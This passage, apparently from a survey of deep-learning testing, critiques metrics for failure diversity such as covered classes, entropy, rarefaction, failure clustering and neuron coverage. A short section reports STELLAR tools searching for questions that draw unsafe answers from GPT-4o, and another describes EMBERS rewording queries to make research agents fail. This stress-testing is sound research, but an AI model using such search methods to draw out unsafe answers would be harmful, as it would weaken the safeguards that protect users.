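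One of the impartiality scores that Harel-Canada and colleagues report is also doubtful. They altered 300 handwritten digits to raise neuron coverage, after which the network labelled 45% of them as 8, and they report an output impartiality of 0.26. With 45% labelled as 8, the score should be at least 0.30, which it would be if the other 55% all had the same label. It would be 0.82 if the 55% were spread evenly over the other nine digits. The outputs are skewed towards 8, but probably less than the reported score suggests.

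Taking the exponential of the entropy avoids having to choose a divisor. *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients of species diversity?* (Engel, Blowes and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as an effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. Tool A's failures have an effective number of exp(0.325) = 1.4 classes, and Tool B's have 10. I find this easier to interpret than a score from 0 to 1, since a tester can compare it with the number of covered classes.

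### DeepWalk's diversity results

Yuan and colleagues report the number of covered classes for one ImageNet network and three CIFAR-10 networks. When a tool covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they also report the scaled entropy, multiplied by 100.

| Tool | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 849 | 10 (99.05) | 10 (98.98) | 10 (98.84) |
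| DeepHunter | 691 | 10 (73.91) | 10 (69.13) | 10 (69.04) |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | 524 | 10 (94.76) | 9 | 10 (91.29) |
| DeepTest | 306 | 10 (68.08) | 9 | 7 |
| TensorFuzz | 297 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

On ImageNet, the tools differ clearly in how many classes they cover. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, four of the five tools cover every class, so entropy is needed to rank them. DeepWalk has the highest entropy, and DeepSmartFuzzer's is well above DeepHunter's.

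The entropy scores are easy to misread because they change slowly near their maximum. DeepWalk's score of 0.99 is possible even if one label had 17% of the failures and the other nine had about 9% each. DeepHunter's 0.74 would result if one label had 54% and the other nine split the rest evenly.

The tie-break also gives a lot of weight to a single failure. Suppose one tool finds 1,000 failures, 991 with the label 8 and one with each of the other nine labels. Another tool finds 999 failures spread evenly over nine labels. The rule ranks the first tool higher because it covers ten classes, although its failure evenness is 0.03 and the second tool's is 0.95.

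*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* is a milder case. It uses the same rule to compare ways of guiding a fuzzer on ImageNet. With NLC as the guide, the fuzzer found 9,975 failures covering 732 classes, with a scaled entropy of 0.88. With neuron coverage, it found 3,309 failures covering 672 classes, with a scaled entropy of 0.91. The rule favours NLC. But if the scaled entropy is again the entropy divided by the log of the number of observed classes, the effective number of classes was about 330 with NLC and 370 with neuron coverage, which reverses the order. NLC's 60 extra classes may simply come from having three times as many failures.

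### Why more failures cover more classes

Suppose failures fall at random and evenly over K classes. The chance that a given failure misses a particular class is 1 − 1/K, so the chance that all F failures miss it is (1 − 1/K)^F. The expected number of covered classes is therefore

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^F).

If each failure is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 classes, 1,000 failures are expected to cover about 632 classes and 5,000 about 993. The tool with 5,000 failures covers over 50% more classes, even though its failures are no more varied. If the classes have unequal shares p, the expected number covered by F failures is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^F over all classes, which *The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity* describes as Hurlbert's diversity.

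This effect probably explains part of the DeepWalk table. Yuan and colleagues do not say which run the class counts come from, but it was probably the one guided by neuron coverage, because their retraining experiment uses DeepHunter's failures from that run. TensorFuzz found only eight failures on MobileNet-V2 in that run, and they covered five classes. Eight failures assigned at random to ten equally likely classes would cover 5.7 on average, so TensorFuzz's low class count is not evidence that its failures were unusually alike.

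On ImageNet, the order by covered classes is almost the same as the order by failures.

| Tool | Failures on ResNet-50, guided by neuron coverage | Covered classes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 19,679 | 849 |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 691 |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | 3,963 | 524 |
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 297 |
| DeepTest | 614 | 306 |

The exception is DeepTest, which covered nine more classes than TensorFuzz with 169 fewer failures.

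Ecologists correct for sample size with a method called rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller random sample would contain. For testing tools, let F be the number of failing inputs, f the number that have a particular wrong label, and n the size of the smaller sample. Then

expected covered classes = Σ [1 − C(F − f, n) / C(F, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs over the labels. The fraction is the chance that the sample contains no failure with that label.

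In random samples of ten failures, Tool A covers 1.7 classes on average and Tool B covers 6.6. In samples of 300, which include all of Tool B's failures, Tool A covers 2 classes and Tool B covers 10. Tool A has far more failures than Tool B, so its low class count is not a result of sample size.

The DeepWalk table does not give the number of failures for each label, so a reader cannot apply the formula to it but can still set limits on the result. A random sample of 7,455 of DeepWalk's 19,679 failures would include any given failure with a probability of 38%. A class with one failure would therefore stay covered 38% of the time, and a class with more failures would stay covered more often. On average, the sample would cover between 322 and 849 classes. DeepHunter's 691 is within this range, so the published numbers are not enough to determine which tool's failures are more varied on ImageNet.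 They are enough to compare DeepTest and TensorFuzz. A smaller sample of TensorFuzz's failures could cover at most 297 classes, so DeepTest would still cover more classes with equal numbers of failures.

*On species richness and rarefaction* also describes a way to equalise how complete the samples are instead of how many individuals they contain. For testing tools, equal sample sizes are simpler and probably sufficient.

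Rarefaction treats the failures as independent draws, which they often are not. If one seed produces 500 near-copies of the same failure, a random sample will contain many of them and cover few classes. Drawing one failure from each defeated seed before applying the formula would reduce this problem.

### Whether failures should be evenly spread

Near-copies also lower failure evenness. If a tester adds 1,000 noisy copies of one of Tool B's failing digits, as in the earlier example, Tool B still covers ten classes but its failure evenness falls from 1 to 0.42. Evenness is therefore a useful check on an inflated total, although 1,000 distinct failures with the same wrong label would lower it just as much.

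*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests and should have a known upper limit. The number of covered classes meets all three conditions. Failure evenness does not meet the first, so it cannot measure progress during a test. A tool that tries to maximise evenness may score higher by discarding real failures.

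An even spread of failures across classes is not always the right goal. A network might read digits almost perfectly but often confuse 4 with 9. A tool that finds only this weakness covers two classes, and its failure evenness cannot exceed ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30. A tool could score higher only by finding rarer mistakes, which may matter less to the network's users.

A tool can also spread its failures evenly across classes without finding varied weaknesses. Some attacks choose a wrong label in advance and then compute the faint noise that makes the network return it. Such an attack could reach a failure evenness close to 1 by working through all ten labels. Noise that doesn't target particular labels can have a similar effect. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, two standard noise-based attacks fooled every tested network more than 98% of the time, and the wrong labels were spread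 evenly across all the classes. Retraining a network to resist this kind of noise might remove most of these failures at once, whatever their labels.

Covered classes are more informative when several tools test the same network. If Tool B's failures are valid and have kept their labels, the network can wrongly return any of the ten digits, and Tool A has missed eight of them. Tool A's score is then evidence about the tool as well as the network. The same argument doesn't work for evenness, because nobody knows how evenly the network's mistakes are spread across the digits.

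Even when failures are valid, labels are only a rough guide to their causes. A network that misclassifies dark pictures may give them many different labels, so one weakness can produce failures in many classes. A network may also mistake a 3 for an 8 because of a thick stroke and a 0 for an 8 because of a stray line, so the same wrong label has two causes. Grouping failures by the similarity of their inputs avoids relying on labels.

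### Networks that return a number

A driving network that outputs a steering angle has no classes to count. Yuan and colleagues call class counts and entropy infeasible for such regression networks. They argue instead that DeepWalk changes many aspects of a scene, such as the buildings and the colour of the car, so its failures probably have different causes. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than measure it.

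Harel-Canada and colleagues calculate output impartiality for driving networks, using the 25 two-degree intervals described earlier as classes. The score depends heavily on the roads in the test suite. If the road is straight in 80% of the pictures, so that their correct steering angles fall in the same interval, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 24, a network that makes no mistakes scores only 0.35. The score also doesn't account for how far apart the intervals are.

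Other measures don't need classes. Guo and colleagues describe DRLFuzz, a testing tool that uses the average distance between all pairs of its generated inputs. A tester could apply the same measure to the failing inputs or to the sizes of the steering errors. But this average can be higher for values clustered at the extremes than for values spread evenly. Errors of 5, 5, 15 and 15 degrees have an average distance of 6.7 degrees, while four evenly spaced errors from 5 to 15 degrees have an average distance of only 5.6, although they are all different.

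CIT4DNN, another tool in the survey, measures the variety of its inputs with a feature map, a grid whose axes are properties of the input, such as the brightness of the picture and the sharpness of the bend. With two properties and ten bands for each, the grid has 100 cells, and the tester counts the cells that contain at least one input. Counting only failing inputs gives a measure much like covered classes, and it works for both classifiers and regression networks. The result depends on the properties and band widths the tester chooses. More failures also fill more cells, so a fair comparison needs rarefaction here too, with cells in place of labels.

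## Diversity by cause: grouping failures that share an origin

Suppose a network labels two photographs of cats as dogs. One shows a cat on a lawn, where most of the dogs in the training data were, and the other is blurred. The first failure calls for more training pictures of cats outdoors, and the second for more blurred pictures. But both have the same true label and the same wrong label, so counting distinct wrong labels, or even distinct pairs of true and wrong labels, would group them as one kind of error.

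To count the faults a tool has exposed, a tester would have to group the failures it found by cause. Nobody can observe the cause of a misclassification directly, so researchers count clusters of similar failures instead.

### From misclassified images to clusters

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* describes the method in detail:

1. Run the trained network on the training images and the test images, and collect every image that it misclassifies.
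2. Pass each of these images through VGG16, here a separate classifier trained on ImageNet, and record 512 numbers from one of its later layers. These features describe the shapes and colours in the image.
3. Add two more numbers, one for the true label and one for the wrong label.
4. Compress the 514 numbers into a shorter list with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. With hundreds of dimensions, the points are so thinly spread that clustering methods struggle to find boundaries between groups.
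5. Apply HDBSCAN, which treats each region where the points lie close together as a cluster. The clusters can have any shape.
6. Discard the points in sparse regions as noise, and count the clusters.

Each cluster counts as one fault. A test suite detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

| Network and dataset | Misclassified images | Test images discarded as noise | Clusters |
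|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 9,270 | 58 | 85 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 11,296 | 72 | 137 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 6,793 | 101 | 141 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 56 | 187 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 78 | 177 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 3,160 | 213 | 147 |

The 12-layer network misclassified less than a third as many images as LeNet-5 did on MNIST, but its failures form more than twice as many clusters. LeNet-5's 85 clusters could mostly correspond to the 90 possible pairs of true and wrong labels. The 12-layer network has 187 clusters, more than the number of pairs, so some clusters must separate failures that have the same true and wrong labels.

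### Whether a cluster is a fault

The researchers tested the method by retraining the network. If the network misclassifies the images in a cluster for the same reason, training on some of them should correct its errors on the others. For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster. They then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters, and averaged the results over five random splits. The original network had misclassified all these images, so its baseline accuracy was 0%.

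| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The ten separate results for the 12-layer network average 64.64%, so the published 66.64% is probably a misprint. With either figure, retraining on part of a cluster helped the rest of that cluster more than twice as much as it helped other clusters. This is good evidence that the clusters are useful for repairing a network, but weaker evidence that each cluster is one fault.

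Retraining on one cluster also corrected more than a quarter of the images in the others. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* suggests that some faults are related, so that fixing one partly fixes another. But the gain hardly depended on which cluster the researchers used, ranging only from 27.1% to 28.6% for the 12-layer network. Retraining by itself could explain such a constant gain, because a retrained network makes somewhat different mistakes and the researchers had picked only images that the old one got wrong. The experiment did not include a network retrained on the original data alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the added images.

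Labels could explain part of the difference between the two columns. The true label is one of the clustering features, so images in a cluster tend to share it. Training on misclassified cat images with the label "cat" makes the network more likely to predict "cat", which corrects other misclassified cat images regardless of what caused the original mistakes. Groups based only on pairs of labels might therefore pass the same test.

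The experiment also covered only ten of 187 clusters for one network and ten of 177 for the other, because many clusters were too small to split.

The number of clusters depends on the settings too. The researchers tried several configurations of UMAP and HDBSCAN and kept the one with the best scores on two measures of cluster quality. One of these, the silhouette score, compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

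silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. The chosen configurations averaged between 0.64 and 0.75. A high score shows that the groups are distinct in feature space, but not that they have distinct causes.

The minimum cluster size matters most when tools find different numbers of failures. In the invented example, Tool B's 300 failing inputs can form at most 60 clusters if each needs at least five members, and at most 15 if each needs at least 20. With a minimum of 20, Tool A's 2,000 failing inputs could still form 100. A large minimum size therefore favours the tool with more failures, even if they are less varied.

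A failure is not counted if it is the only one with its cause, because a single point cannot form a cluster. The researchers discarded between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images for each network and treated the number of clusters as a minimum number of faults. If each discarded image had its own cause, the count for the SVHN network would rise from 147 to 360. Discarding these images is reasonable when estimating a network's main weaknesses, but it is a drawback when comparing tools, because a tool gets no credit for a rare failure that no other tool found.

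All the clustered images came from ordinary datasets. Images from a testing tool may cluster differently, because VGG16's features also respond to blur and noise. A network might misread noisy and blurred digits for the same reason, but the method could put them in two clusters because they look different.

### Clusters in the invented example

Tool A's failing inputs form three clusters and Tool B's form 25. Each tool ran for an hour, so Tool A took 1,200 seconds per cluster and Tool B took 144. Including Tool B's two hours of training raises its time to 432 seconds per cluster, still little more than a third of Tool A's. Tool A found a failure every 1.8 seconds, but its clusters average 667 failures each, compared with 12 for Tool B.

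These times apply only to the hour the tools ran. Tool A would probably not find three more clusters in a second hour, because most new failures would fall into clusters it had already found. Correcting for sample size would increase Tool B's advantage.

The comparison is fair only if the tester pools the failures of both tools and clusters them together. Separate clusterings may use different settings and divide the failures more finely for one tool than for the other. Pooling also shows whether the tools find the same clusters. If Tool A's three clusters are all among Tool B's 25, running Tool A adds no new clusters, but if none of them are, the tester has a reason to run both. However, adding a third tool later means clustering again, which can change the counts for the first two.

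The clusters should also contain only valid inputs whose original labels are still correct. Three quarters of Tool A's failing inputs are invalid, and unreadable pictures can form a dense cluster as easily as readable ones.

### Cheaper substitutes for clusters

Clustering requires a suitable way to describe the inputs and many choices of settings, so researchers often use a simpler measure. The LATTE paper counts the different wrong labels found per seed, which gives a tool credit for making one seed fail in several ways. But a single weakness, such as trouble with dark digits, can produce several wrong labels for the same seed.

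Pairs of true and wrong labels, often called confusion pairs, are just as easy to compute and give slightly finer groups, but they cannot separate the two cats at the start of this section.

Neither count works when the output is free text. *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents, which are language-model systems that split a question into parts, search the web and write an answer. The tool starts from questions, called seeds, that an agent has answered correctly three times. It then rewords the question or the agent's own search queries in ways meant to keep the right answer the same. It has nine rewording rules, such as replacing a name with an indirect description or adding irrelevant facts. Two inputs count as different if they come from different seeds or if the last rule applied to them was different. The largest set in the study has 400 seeds, which allows 3,600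 combinations of seed and last rule.

The combination of seed and rule is easy to record, but it describes how the tool made the input, not why the agent failed. If an agent can't handle translated names, the translation rule might produce a failure from each of the 400 seeds, and one weakness would look like 400. Li and colleagues use the combinations to decide which inputs to alter further. To compare the tool with others, they count failures, and they note that a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more distinct defects.

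Before building the tool, they also came closer to finding causes by examining 384 runs in which agents had answered incorrectly and tracing each back to the earliest error that the agent never corrected. The errors fell into nine categories, and about two thirds of the runs went wrong while the agent was splitting up the question. In one case, an agent had to add two years together but added up their digits instead. This kind of analysis relies on the written record that agents leave of their steps, whereas an image classifier leaves only its neuron activity. Reading hundreds of records also takes a lot of time.

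Other measures use distances between inputs. Geometric diversity, which *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* adapts for testing, puts the features of each input in a row of a matrix V and calculates

geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ),

where det is the determinant and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. For two inputs with two features each, this is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two rows span. Inputs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Inputs with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are much more alike, score 0.01.

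The researchers checked geometric diversity on sets of 100 images, starting with one class and adding the others one at a time. It rose with every added class, while a measure based on how well the images compress together stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 and took about an hour per set. Geometric diversity falls to zero if any two inputs have identical features, so duplicates have to be removed first. It is also zero when there are more inputs than features, so with 512 features it could not be used to score Tool A's 2,000 failing inputs.

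Mzoughi and colleagues judge the diversity of a tool's inputs by how much the size of its alterations varies. This variation can be high even when every failure has the same cause. A tool that darkens some digits slightly and the rest heavily would have high variation, even if the network misreads them all because they are dark. Another tool might rotate some digits, blur others and thin the strokes of the rest, changing the pixels by the same total amount each time. Its variation would be zero, although its failures may well have three causes.

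### Counting starting points

The difference between failures and faults is especially visible in agents that learn by trial and error, because a search can try thousands of slightly different starting positions. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, looked for situations where such an agent does worse than it could. They trained a second agent on recordings of the first and counted a bug whenever the second earned a higher reward from the same starting position. They divided each dimension of the starting position into five intervals, or 100 for the simple MountainCar task, and counted the resulting grid cells that contained at least one bug. The table gives averages over five two-hour runs with the most successful type of second agent.

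| Task | Bugs | Cells with a bug | Cells per 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 105.6 | 81.0 | 77 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car up a hill) | 3,752.0 | 58.2 | 1.6 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 5,450.0 | 467.4 | 8.6 |
| Hopper (hop forward on one leg) | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 | 95 |
| Walker2D (walk on two legs) | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 | 98 |

In MountainCar, only the car's starting position varies, so there are probably just 100 cells. Hopper's starting position consists of many joint angles and velocities, and ten such dimensions with five intervals each already give almost ten million cells. Even closely related bugs on Hopper will therefore rarely share a cell, so their spread across cells does not show that they are far more varied than the bugs on MountainCar.

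Cell counts are more useful for comparing methods on the same task. On MountainCar, one of the other types of second agent found 72% more bugs than the third (2,144 versus 1,243), but its lead in cells (23.8 versus 19.8) was within the margin of error.

He and colleagues also report the average distance between all pairs of bugs. On Hopper, it was 0.014 for all three types, although their bug counts ranged from 875 to 1,739.

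### Grouping failures by behaviour

Two agents can start from different positions and fail in the same way. *DreamTest* therefore clusters failures by what happened during the run. It describes a parking failure by the car's path, a humanoid's fall by the height of its torso over time, and a driving failure by the car's distance from the centre of the road. It then sorts these records into k groups using k-means, a standard clustering method.

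Each method could propose 50 tests per run. On the driving task, one combination of a genetic search with the paper's own failure predictor produced an average of 36.8 failures, but 33.0 of them exactly repeated failures recorded during training. The 3.8 new ones covered an average of 1.1 clusters, so most runs found only one kind of new failure, if any. Ranking 3,000 random roads with the same predictor and testing the top 50 found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

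*DreamTest* offers a plausible explanation for why a more accurate predictor of failures can produce a less varied set of them. The predictor was accurate enough to identify the dangerous area around a known failing road, and the genetic search stayed there, making small changes that led to the same crash. Less accurate predictors gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search leave that area.

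The paper avoids relying on a single number of clusters, k, by repeating the comparison for every k from 2 to 40. With ranking as the search method, its predictor covered the most clusters at almost every k on the parking and humanoid tasks. On the driving task, several competitors covered more clusters than the predictor at small values of k and fewer at large ones, so a comparison at a single k could have favored either side.

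Behaviour records differ in length from run to run, so *DreamTest* pads the shorter ones with zeros. In the driving task, a distance of zero from the centre of the road also describes a car that is driving perfectly, so two cars that leave the road in the same way, one early and one late, may end up in different groups. The paper describes both new failures and behaviour clusters as proxies for distinct faults.

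### Equal samples for chatbots

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* has the most careful comparison of this kind. It introduces STELLAR-D, which extends STELLAR by rewarding questions that differ from those that already caused failures. A variant, STELLAR-DS, also draws several random candidates whenever it replaces a question and keeps the one that differs most from the earlier failures. All the tools removed near-duplicate questions, those with a similarity score above 0.8.

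The researchers pooled the failures from all methods, represented each by its question and the chatbot's answer, and clustered them once. They then sampled the same number of failures from each method, equal to the fewest that any method had found, and repeated this 20 times. For each sample, they measured the share of clusters covered and how evenly the failures were spread over the clusters, using the same entropy measure as for class labels. The table shows the results for one language model, GPT-4o, in tests for unsafe answers.

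| Method | Failures in two hours | Clusters covered by equal samples | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 216 | 58% | 0.79 |
| STELLAR-DS | 114 | 69% | 0.87 |
| STELLAR-D | 96 | 74% | 0.89 |
| Systematic combinations of features | 79 | 73% | 0.89 |
| Random questions | 77 | 76% | 0.90 |
| ASTRAL (an earlier tool) | 73 | 50% | 0.80 |

STELLAR found almost three times as many failures as random questions did, but a sample of its failures covered fewer clusters. Average coverage over all five systems was 78% for both random questions and STELLAR-DS, 77% for STELLAR-D and 72% for STELLAR. STELLAR-DS usually finds more failures than random questions do, but its failures are no more varied on average.

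Comparing equal-sized samples shows which tool covers more clusters when a tester can examine only a fixed number of failures. It doesn't show which tool reaches the most clusters in two hours. STELLAR's full set of 216 failures covers at least as many clusters as a sample from it, and probably more, so STELLAR could still reach more clusters than random testing. A study can report cluster counts for both the equal samples and the full sets from the same clustering.

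Coverage also reaches a ceiling, as it does with class labels. On an industrial car-control system, every method averaged 95% or 96% coverage, so coverage could not distinguish them. Evenness on the same system ranged from 0.87 to 0.93.

### Whether diversity should be a goal

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that testers of neural networks should not aim for diversity at all. In ordinary software, a bug can be anywhere, so it makes sense to run as many different parts of the program as possible. But when testers look for a specific kind of bug, they do better with directed testing, which favours inputs that come closer to triggering it. The paper treats testing a classifier as this second kind of task, because testers have a precise goal, which is to find an input that the network mislabels.

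The network's own scores show how close an input is to that goal. Wang and colleagues define a margin score,

margin = highest score among the wrong classes − score of the right class.

If a network gives a handwritten 4 a score of 7.0 for "4", 6.2 for "9" and lower scores for all other digits, the margin is 6.2 − 7.0 = −0.8. An alteration that raises the margin to −0.1 brings the picture closer to failure, and the network misclassifies it once the margin is above zero.

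They compared this score with several diversity measures. Each test image went through up to five rounds of alterations such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness. In each round, the altered version that scored best on the measure being tested became the starting point for the next. The table shows how often the network still gave the expected label, so lower numbers mean a more successful search. For MNIST, the expected label is the one the network gave the unaltered image.

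| Measure | CIFAR-100, round 1 | CIFAR-100, round 5 | MNIST, round 1 | MNIST, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin score | 3.10% | 0.01% | 8.65% | 0.00% |
| Change in a middle layer | 7.33% | 0.77% | 29.37% | 8.43% |
| Change in the final layer | 4.77% | 0.23% | 18.53% | 1.57% |

The margin score was best in every column, and its lead was much larger when the only alterations were tiny changes to the pixels. In that setting, gradient-based versions of the directed scores were close to ten times as effective as the diversity measures after three rounds. Part of that lead comes from the search method, because a gradient indicates which tiny change is most promising, while the diversity measures could only be used to select from 140 random changes. But the ordinary margin score, which was used in the same way, also did better than the diversity measures.

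This is convincing evidence that a tester who wants misclassifications should search for them directly. It doesn't settle whether diversity helps find faults, because the experiment measured only how often the network failed. The results would have been the same if a single weakness had caused every failure. Two of the diversity measures compare an altered image only with its own original, so they weren't designed to make the failures differ from one another. Wang and colleagues define a bug as a misclassification, so failures with the same cause count as separate bugs.

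*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* gives the main counterargument, that redundant failures waste computation and labelling effort. This argument is strongest when testers select inputs from an unlabelled collection, because a person has to label each one. A generator usually takes the label from the seed, so another failure takes only machine time until somebody has to check it. At ten seconds per check, checking ten failing inputs from each of Tool A's three clusters takes five minutes, while checking all 2,000 takes more than five and a half hours. The smaller sample would probably reveal almost as much about what is wrong with the network.

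The direct evidence that varied inputs expose more faults is modest. The same paper drew 60 random samples of images at each of several sizes and compared each sample's geometric diversity with the number of fault clusters it covered. On four of the networks, the rank correlation was between 0.25 and 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. More diverse samples tended to cover more clusters, but most of the variation between samples had other sources.

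The test's design could also favour diversity, because the diversity measure and the clusters both use VGG16 features. A sample spread widely over these features is more likely to fall in many clusters, whatever caused the failures. The researchers checked for this by clustering the whole test set, including correctly classified images. Samples that covered more of these general clusters did not cover more fault clusters, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

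The two goals can be combined. Aghababaeyan and colleagues select images with a search that maximises both geometric diversity and the network's uncertainty, measured by the Gini score:

Gini score = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the probability that the network gives to each class. A network that is split evenly between two classes scores 0.5, and one that is 99% sure of a single class scores about 0.02. Their tool found up to 4 percentage points more faults than the next best method and up to 14 more than the weakest method that also used only the network's outputs, leaving out random selection. These faults are again clusters of VGG16 features, so the better retraining results mentioned earlier are more independent evidence in its favour.

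Wang and colleagues accept that diversity has uses beyond finding misclassifications. If all the test images show people from one group, a tester will not notice that a network works badly for another group, even if the search finds many failures. They also think diversity measures may suit systems that combine neural networks with ordinary software, where bugs can be anywhere.

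## Neuron coverage as a substitute for failure and diversity measures

Most of the measures described so far require failing inputs, and grouping those inputs by cause involves many debatable decisions. Neuron coverage requires only a record of how active each neuron was, so it can be computed without failures or labels. It is also quick to compute, taking 2.3 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. In Guo and colleagues' survey, 29 of the studies evaluate generators by the coverage they reach or gain.

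### Calculating neuron coverage

The tester chooses a threshold, t, and counts the neurons that exceed it:

neuron coverage = number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in the suite / number of neurons in the network.

Harel-Canada and colleagues first scale the outputs in each layer so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The table shows invented outputs for a layer of five neurons and a test suite of two pictures.

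| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second picture | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the first picture activates neurons 2, 3 and 4, and the second adds neuron 1, so coverage is 4/5 = 80%. At a threshold of 0.75, the first picture activates only neuron 4 and the second only neuron 3, so coverage is 40%.

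The threshold matters just as much in real networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the neuron coverage that unaltered images achieved on eight networks. Coverage averaged 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

The formula in their paper, which they attribute to Pei and colleagues, counts a neuron only if every input activates it. This must be a mistake, because adding inputs to the suite could then never raise coverage. In the example, coverage would be 40% at the lower threshold and zero at the higher one.

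### The analogy with code coverage

A test suite cannot reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs, so testers of ordinary software try to run as many lines as they can. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to neurons. It can substitute for a count of faults only if suites with higher coverage exercise more of the network's behaviour and exercising more behaviour reveals more faults.

The first premise is doubtful because a neuron below the threshold still passes a number to the next layer and can affect the label, whereas a line of code that doesn't run has no effect on the output. Coverage also ignores combinations of neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both activates both neurons, so a picture of a stop sign on an empty road would add nothing to coverage. A network with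 n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, and a suite can reach 100% coverage with one of them.

Coverage can also reach its maximum long before testing is complete. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, the CIFAR-10 training images alone can activate every neuron of a ResNet at a threshold of 0.2. Further tests then can't raise coverage, even if they expose new mistakes.

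On the second premise, Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties. A suite of only rare, difficult inputs may cause many failures despite low coverage, while a large suite of ordinary inputs may have high coverage but cause few failures. They think a good suite needs both kinds of input.

### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the premises by generating test suites with deliberately raised coverage, starting from two standard attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change to an image that alters the network's answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit.

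They then added a term to each attack that rewards evenly spread neuron activity. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the quantity to minimise became

attack loss + size of the disturbance + λ × unevenness of the neurons' activity.

The attack loss falls as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The unevenness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the activity in a layer and a uniform distribution. Reducing it makes inactive neurons more active, which tends to raise coverage. The weight λ, which ranged from 0 to 100,000, sets how much reducing unevenness matters compared with fooling the network.

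The researchers varied the attack settings, λ and the layers that the new term affected, which produced 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two for driving. The new term raised coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% of its original value, and by 99% at most.

They then calculated how coverage correlated with the share of altered images that the network got wrong, the naturalness of the images, and output impartiality, which is how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the classes. There are 64 correlations for each property. For failures and impartiality, these come from eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. For naturalness, they come from four networks and two scores, the Inception Score and the FID, with the same attacks and thresholds. In the table, a correlation is strong if it is at least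 0.7.

| Property of the suite | Strong correlations in the hoped-for direction | Correlations in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fail | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Output impartiality | 3 | 21 |

Even the two strong correlations with failures are hardly separate results, since both come from the same network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67, which would have supported the opposite conclusion.

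The tests for impartiality also showed that some digits activate more neurons than others, with 8 near the top of the ranking at most thresholds and 6 near the bottom. A tool can therefore raise coverage by making other digits look more like an 8 to the network, which skews the suite. This probably explains why the network labelled 45% of the altered digits as 8 in the experiment described earlier.

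The researchers also checked test suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, in case their own method had caused the results. They found only one strong positive correlation, between coverage and impartiality for DeepTest at one threshold. Both tools had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

### What the correlations can show

These results are good evidence that a tester can't use coverage to predict which of two such suites contains more failures, but weaker evidence that raising coverage does harm. The abstract states that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected", but the paper later describes the finding as a lack of correlation, not causation. The later description fits the numbers better, because at thresholds above 0 the correlations between coverage and failures average between −0.08 and 0.09 for each attack.

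The strongest sign of harm is that the average attack success rate fell as the weight on coverage rose, from 65% with a weight of 0 to 53% with 1, 43% with 1,000 and 35% with 100,000. But adding any second goal would probably make attacks less successful at fooling the network. The experiment would have needed an equally weighted term unrelated to coverage to separate the two effects.

Each correlation also combines suites made with different settings. Allowing larger changes to the pixels could raise both coverage and failures, while a heavier weight raises coverage and lowers failures. These effects could cancel out and hide a real relationship. About 23% of the suites already had a success rate of 100%, so higher coverage could not raise it further. Eight of the 64 correlations with failures are missing, probably because the success rate never varied for those networks.

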